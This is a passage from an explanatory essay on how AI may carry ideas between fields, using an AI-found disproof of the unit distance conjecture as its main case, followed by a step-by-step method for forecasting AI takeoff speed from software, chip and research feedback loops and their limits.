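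The result is an arrangement with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Any fixed δ above zero disproves the conjecture, even one this small.

### What mathematicians made of the proof

Nine mathematicians simplified the proof and gave their views on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They broadly describe the proof as a real transfer of methods, with some qualifications. Others had already used number systems of this kind to pack spheres and design error-correcting codes, and the idea of trying them on problems like this one wasn't entirely new. The new step was to let the systems become more and more complicated. The published part of the model's reasoning includes the point where it made the connection, writing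 that "Number fields deserve a closer look."

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks people missed the proof because several unlikely things had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise the old grid, and know enough number theory to complete the proof. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Only the last condition requires knowledge of a distant field; the others depend on how mathematicians choose to spend their time, and an AI model has time to try ideas that are unlikely to work.

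Timothy Gowers suggests a way to compare these advantages. A proof's difficulty depends partly on how many hints an expert would need to find it, where each hint is a series of yes-or-no answers. Without hints, an expert could try every possible series, but each extra answer doubles the number to try. Twenty answers would take about a million attempts, far too many for a person but perhaps feasible for a computer. Gowers guessed that this proof needed fairly few hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would have needed considerably more. But he expected AI to soon solve many problems that would be harder to dismiss as easier than they looked.

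The strongest sign that knowledge had passed between fields is that mathematicians later used the idea on another problem. Erdős had also conjectured that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. Pairing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 with each other and with themselves gives seven different sums and nine different products, while 1, 2, 4 and 8 give ten sums and seven products. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, used related techniques to find sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than he conjectured. Their paper, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), cites Alon and colleagues. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers.

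Thomas Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the first proof taught mathematicians something about geometry. The proof showed that number theory has more to offer than they had suspected, but it didn't provide new geometric tools.

Other AI results are less clearly examples of transfer. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which implied that certain formulas for moving points in space could never send two points to the same place. The counterexample sends three points to the same place. The mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune that such results give the "how" without the "why". Anyone can check that the formula works, but the formula alone doesn't reveal a method that others could use.

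Persistence also explains some successes. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for half a century, after its users told it not to give up. A longer search may lead the model to a distant idea, but it may also just help the model get further with familiar ones.

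### Telling transfer from wide competence

Suppose a general-purpose AI model designs a useful protein and proves a theorem. It is competent in both fields, but its work in one may not have helped its work in the other, and two specialised models might have done equally well. The model adds research labour to both fields, which is an automation spillover. If it improved the protein with a method from geometry that biologists hadn't used, that would be a knowledge spillover.

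The geometry proof passes this test because its method came from another field. But one famous proof doesn't show how often this happens, since unsuccessful attempts get little attention. A better estimate would start with every problem in a set, solved or not. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Experts could trace the main method in each of the nine solutions and calculate what share came from another area. Newer models solve more problems, so the estimate would need regular updates.

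The experts would also have to exclude answers that already existed, because finding an old answer is useful but doesn't combine ideas in a new way. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind used AI to examine 700 of these problems. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others.

To measure how much the distant knowledge matters, researchers could train two small models on the same data, except that one model's data would leave out number theory, and then give both the same geometry problems and computing power. If the model trained with number theory solved 20 out of 100 problems and the other solved 12, that would suggest number theory accounts for eight of the solutions. A third model, trained without an equal amount of some unrelated subject, would show whether the loss came from missing number theory or just from having less training data. Finding no difference would be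 hard to interpret, because small models might not make connections that large ones can.

Even frequent transfer of ideas between fields might be temporary. The number theory behind the geometry proof had been available for decades, so AI may be working through a backlog of connections that people missed. Suppose there are 1,000 missed connections, new research creates ten more a year, and AI finds 20% of the remaining ones each year. It would find 200 in the first year but only about 35 in the tenth, and the yearly number would eventually settle at ten. In the growth model, clearing a backlog is a one-time gain in knowledge, while a higher φ means each new advance in one field helps the others more from then on.

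The age of the borrowed methods would help tell these cases apart. If AI systems keep borrowing theorems from the 1960s, they are probably clearing the backlog. If they increasingly borrow results from the past few months, including those of other AI systems, new ideas are moving between fields faster. That would give a forecaster a reason to raise φ.

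## Turning the evidence into a forecast of takeoff speed

A forecast of takeoff speed combines how strong a feedback loop is with how long it takes. There are four steps:

1. Choose the loop: AI software alone, software and chips, or all research.
2. Set its strength, which is how much of a gain in AI comes back as further gains.
3. Set its delay, which is how long a gain takes to come back.
4. Apply limits, such as experiments that researchers have to run one after another.

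### Choosing the loop

A forecast of the next year or two would naturally focus on software. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip design, then chip factories. Software research needs no physical work, and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Chip researchers mostly work outside these companies, often learn their skills by apprenticeship, and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Automating the factories would also require advanced robots.

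The choice also depends on what the forecast is meant to predict. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help the rest of the economy. AI could rapidly get better at making training cheaper while improving slowly at running a hospital. In that case, the software loop would be enough to forecast progress in AI research, but not economic growth.

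*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* proposes comparing loops by their recursive reproduction number, R. This is the boost that a gain in AI gives to later research, divided by how much harder the same gain makes that research. If a gain makes later research 6% more productive but also 4% harder, R is 1.5. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. In the basic model, a bigger research budget speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress alone doesn't show that R is above 1.

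When research is very fast, a gain grows at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, where τ is the length of the cycle. With invented values, a software loop with R = 1.5 and a three-month cycle could double a gain about every five months, while a factory loop with R = 3 and a two-year cycle would need about 15 months. The software loop is about three times as fast despite its lower R, although it may also run out of easy improvements sooner.

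### Setting the strength

Forethought gives rough odds that progress would keep accelerating once AI has fully automated the work in each loop:

| Loop | Returns to research (r) | Chance by itself | Chance with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Up to about 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought adjusts the historical value of 5 using several judgements. It cuts the value to 3 because people's thinking makes up only about 60% of the inputs to chip research. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips allow more capable AI as well as more of it, and lowers it to 4 because the easy improvements are running out. Without the doubling, the result would be about 2, which is still above the threshold of 1. For chip production, Forethought argues that twice as many robots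 can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots themselves pushes r above 1.

The loops' chances of accelerating aren't independent. If they were, the chance that at least one of the first two loops accelerated would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.35), or about 83%, instead of 75%. Forethought points out that the same problem could weaken every loop. For example, extra intelligence may not help research much if researchers are mostly waiting for experiments.

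The odds also leave out regulation, conflict and other ways that people might slow AI down. A forecaster who sees a one in four chance that one of these would stop the software loop should lower a 50% forecast to about 38%.

Forethought published these odds in March 2025, and the evidence on software has since become stronger. Tom Davidson, one of the economists behind the growth model in the earlier section, updates his forecast in *Updates from METR report* (2026) based on METR's assessment of Anthropic. He now expects AI to automate its own research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

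Davidson considers how gains in AI software feed back into further gains. Recent models have added much more research labour than Davidson expected. Progress also roughly doubled without being held back by a shortage of computing power, which counts against the strictest views about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still appear later. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerates after that.

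### Setting the delay

The best available starting point for spillovers from other fields is the decay rate of 0.17 a year from the patent tests. If a field permanently increases its output of knowledge, the share of the eventual effect that has reached its neighbours after t years is 1 − e^(−0.17t). The table compares these shares with those for a half-life of one year, which AI might make possible.

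| Time since the improvement | Historical half-life (about four years) | Half-life of one year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4% | 16% |
| One year | 16% | 50% |
| Four years | 49% | 94% |
| Ten years | 82% | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the eventual effect stays the same, so ideas have to help about four times as much at first. If AI only made ideas go out of date sooner, the half-life would also fall, but the eventual effect would be smaller. A forecaster who shortens the half-life therefore needs a reason to think ideas would arrive faster.

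AI can most easily shorten the time it takes to find, read about and adapt an idea. An AI agent can read the whole literature on polymers in the time a chip engineer needs to read a few papers, and thousands of agents can try to adapt what it finds. Experiments, trials and factories are harder to speed up. For example, a medical trial that measures two-year survival takes at least two years.

Suppose a new polymer takes four years to reach chip factories: one to find and adapt the idea, and three to test it and install equipment. If AI makes finding and adapting the idea ten times as fast, the total falls only to 3.1 years. To cut the total to one year, AI would also have to shorten testing and installation from three years to 0.9.

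Some physical delays might shrink too. Accurate simulations could replace some tests, and Forethought notes that some improvements in chip design don't require refitting factories. A forecaster should therefore divide the delay into parts and estimate each one separately.

### Limits on working in parallel

Most growth models assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In a 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell argues that this is implausible because some work has to happen in order. If an improvement takes ten five-day experiments, each depending on the last, it takes 50 days whether there are ten agents or ten million. More agents can run more such sequences at once, but shortening a sequence requires something like faster chips.

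A large research force also has to avoid repeating work, learn from its own results and combine them. Trammell calls the tools for doing this parallelization technology, and gives Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents as an example. What happens after automation depends on how fast these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models are right.
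- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks automated research would probably cause a technological explosion. AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. But the gain from easier coordination could be a single large jump, and copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots.

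Hardly anyone has measured how well AI research can run in parallel. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping. If 1,000 agents made twice as much progress as 100, but 10,000 made only 5% more than 1,000, the limit on useful agents would be somewhere near 1,000. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit moves. Until such results exist, forecasts should be run with and without a limit.

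### Limits from the hardest tasks

Even a brilliant AI system would have to wait for the parts of research it couldn't do. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much this matters. In the paper's main example, machines account for a third of research spending and bottlenecks are about as strong as an earlier study found in the median scientific field. If AI becomes infinitely good at a share a of the research tasks that people do now, and machines become infinitely good at their present tasks, research speeds up by at most:

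1/(⅔ × (1 − a))²

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

So automating additional tasks helps far more than getting better at tasks that machines already do. The limit in the first row may even be too high, because many research machines are microscopes or particle accelerators that better AI wouldn't replace. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, that limit would be 1.44 times.

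The estimate of how strong the bottlenecks are is the least reliable part of this calculation. The earlier study based it on differences between the people on research teams, and AI may not combine with people in the same way. The strength of the bottlenecks also varies by field. Benjamin Jones expects that AI could speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because they consist almost entirely of thinking, but drug development much less. Slow fields would then hold back the whole economy, even if research in fast fields were nearly instant.

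Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole economy and call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers on individual tasks, so a task starts to improve faster once it is automated. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk on the paper, automation accounts for about half of past economic growth.

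In a model where weak links limit output, an infinite amount of software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of its economy. Charles Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the economy has to automate the vast majority of its weak links before growth accelerates.

The resulting forecasts differ widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's figures of 4% higher output by 2040, which is less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly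 because automation could come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

So the disagreement is partly about when tasks will be automated, since a task that is a weak link stops holding back the economy once machines can do it well. For AI research, the rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's work that Claude leads is evidence for early automation. It is much weaker evidence about clinical trials or chip factories, where weak links are still a good reason to expect a slower takeoff.

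Computing power can be a weak link too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a simple example in which capability equals computing power multiplied by algorithm quality, but algorithm quality counts only up to the amount of computing power. With 10 units of computing power, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving them from 10 to 20 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp cutoff, but a shortage of computing power could still slow a software loop while its researchers were making discoveries.

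### Three scenarios in numbers

The next table puts the steps together. The numbers for software and chips are illustrative, and those for other fields combine the patent estimates with an invented increase in research:

- A turn of the software loop takes three months. The first turn makes AI progress 20% faster, and each later turn adds 80% as much as the one before it (16%, then 12.8%, and so on).
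- A turn of the chip loop takes 18 months and makes AI progress 30% faster every time.
- AI immediately triples what all other fields produce. Each 1% increase eventually makes AI progress 0.22% faster, so tripling their output eventually makes it 27% faster. The effect arrives at the historical rate.

Each cell shows how fast AI progress would be compared with its pace before automation, with the contribution of the newly added loop in brackets.

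| Scenario | After one year | After five years | After ten years | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1.7 times | 2.6 times | 2.6 times | How quickly the gains shrink |
| Software and chips | 1.7 times (chips: 1.0) | 5.6 times (chips: 2.2) | 12 times (chips: 4.8) | Whether each turn of the chip loop helps as much as the last |
| All research | 1.8 times (other fields: 1.04) | 6.4 times (other fields: 1.15) | 15 times (other fields: 1.22) | How much other fields help AI, and how soon |

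Software provides nearly all of the speedup in the first year, but by the tenth year chips provide more than software. Ideas from other fields never add more than 22%, even under the generous assumption that those fields triple their output at once.

Better evidence would help most on how quickly the software gains shrink. If they shrank by 10% per turn instead of 20%, software alone would make progress 5.3 times as fast after five years, instead of 2.6 times. Cutting the half-life for ideas from other fields from four years to one would raise their five-year contribution only from 1.15 to 1.26. For other fields to double the pace of AI progress, their effect would have to be almost three times as strong as the patent estimate (0.63 instead of 0.22). AI that was very good at connecting distant ideas might achieve this, but no measurements yet justify assuming it.

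Physical limits affect the later years of the forecast most. Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that software could become about 10¹² times as efficient before reaching physical limits, and chips about 10⁶ times, for a combined gain of 10¹⁸. Software has been improving threefold a year and chips about 1.4-fold, or about 4.2-fold combined, so that gain would take about 29 years at the recent pace. In both scenarios that include chips, AI would make the same progress in about seven years. Growth would have to slow by then, so the figures of 12 and 15 times for the tenth year are too high.

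The hardest tasks could limit the speedup even sooner. With the values in Benjamin Jones's example, research can be 6.4 times as fast only if AI takes over at least 41% of the tasks that people do now. A forecaster who doubts this would happen within five years should lower the five-year figure.

### Checking the forecast against recent progress

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that AI models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth per year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

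If the doubling time is constant, growth is exponential, however short the doubling time is. The growth rate rises only if the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 18 months. The fastest forecasts come from extending an acceleration in a similar way. Cotra points out that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar extrapolation for AI systems that fully run their own improvement, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

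The doubling of pace at Anthropic is a single increase, and its size is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace. The estimate is lower when it includes other companies' models. METR suggests this may be because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

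AI progress has sped up sharply before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived at roughly the same time. So one new method may be able to nearly double the pace without any compounding loop.

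METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, as Lorica reports. That supports starting with the software loop.

Neither this finding nor the growth of time horizons shows how much of the progress came from spillovers. Time horizons measure what models can do, so they would rise equally whether a better training method came from AI researchers, physicists or an AI agent that had read papers from both fields. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the part of the improvement that training compute doesn't explain. A method borrowed from statistics therefore counts as algorithmic progress, and so does one that AI researchers found only because cheaper chips let them run more experiments.

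AI companies could isolate the spillovers by listing their main algorithmic improvements and recording where each idea came from, whether a person or an AI found it, and how many experiments it took. If 15 of 100 improvements used recent ideas from other fields and accounted for 10% of the total gain, a forecaster could use that 10% instead of an average from patents. Repeating this every six months would show whether the share was rising and whether ideas from other fields were reaching AI research sooner.

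### Errors to look for in a forecast

- Using spillovers from the broad economy in a software scenario that lasts months. At the historical rate, only 8% of a spillover's eventual effect arrives within six months. In the scenario where other fields triple their output, that would make AI progress 2% faster, not 27%.
- Treating the chance of acceleration as the chance of a fast takeoff. Forethought gives chip production the best odds of the three loops, but also the longest delay.
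- Applying the same limit twice. The software estimate of 1.2 already includes a reduction for scarce computing power in experiments, so the forecaster shouldn't subtract for that again.
- Confusing the level of output with its growth rate. An economy that is 4% larger by 2040 has barely changed course, while one that grows by 4% a year from 2026 is about 73% larger by then.
- Using the speedup in one kind of task for the whole economy. Much of the evidence on AI progress comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes, and many jobs don't have them.
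- Shortening every delay by the same factor. If AI reads papers 100 times as fast, that doesn't make a chip factory 100 times as quick to build.
- Giving a single date. If changing one uncertain assumption moves the date from three years to thirty, the forecast should include both dates and say what evidence would favour each.
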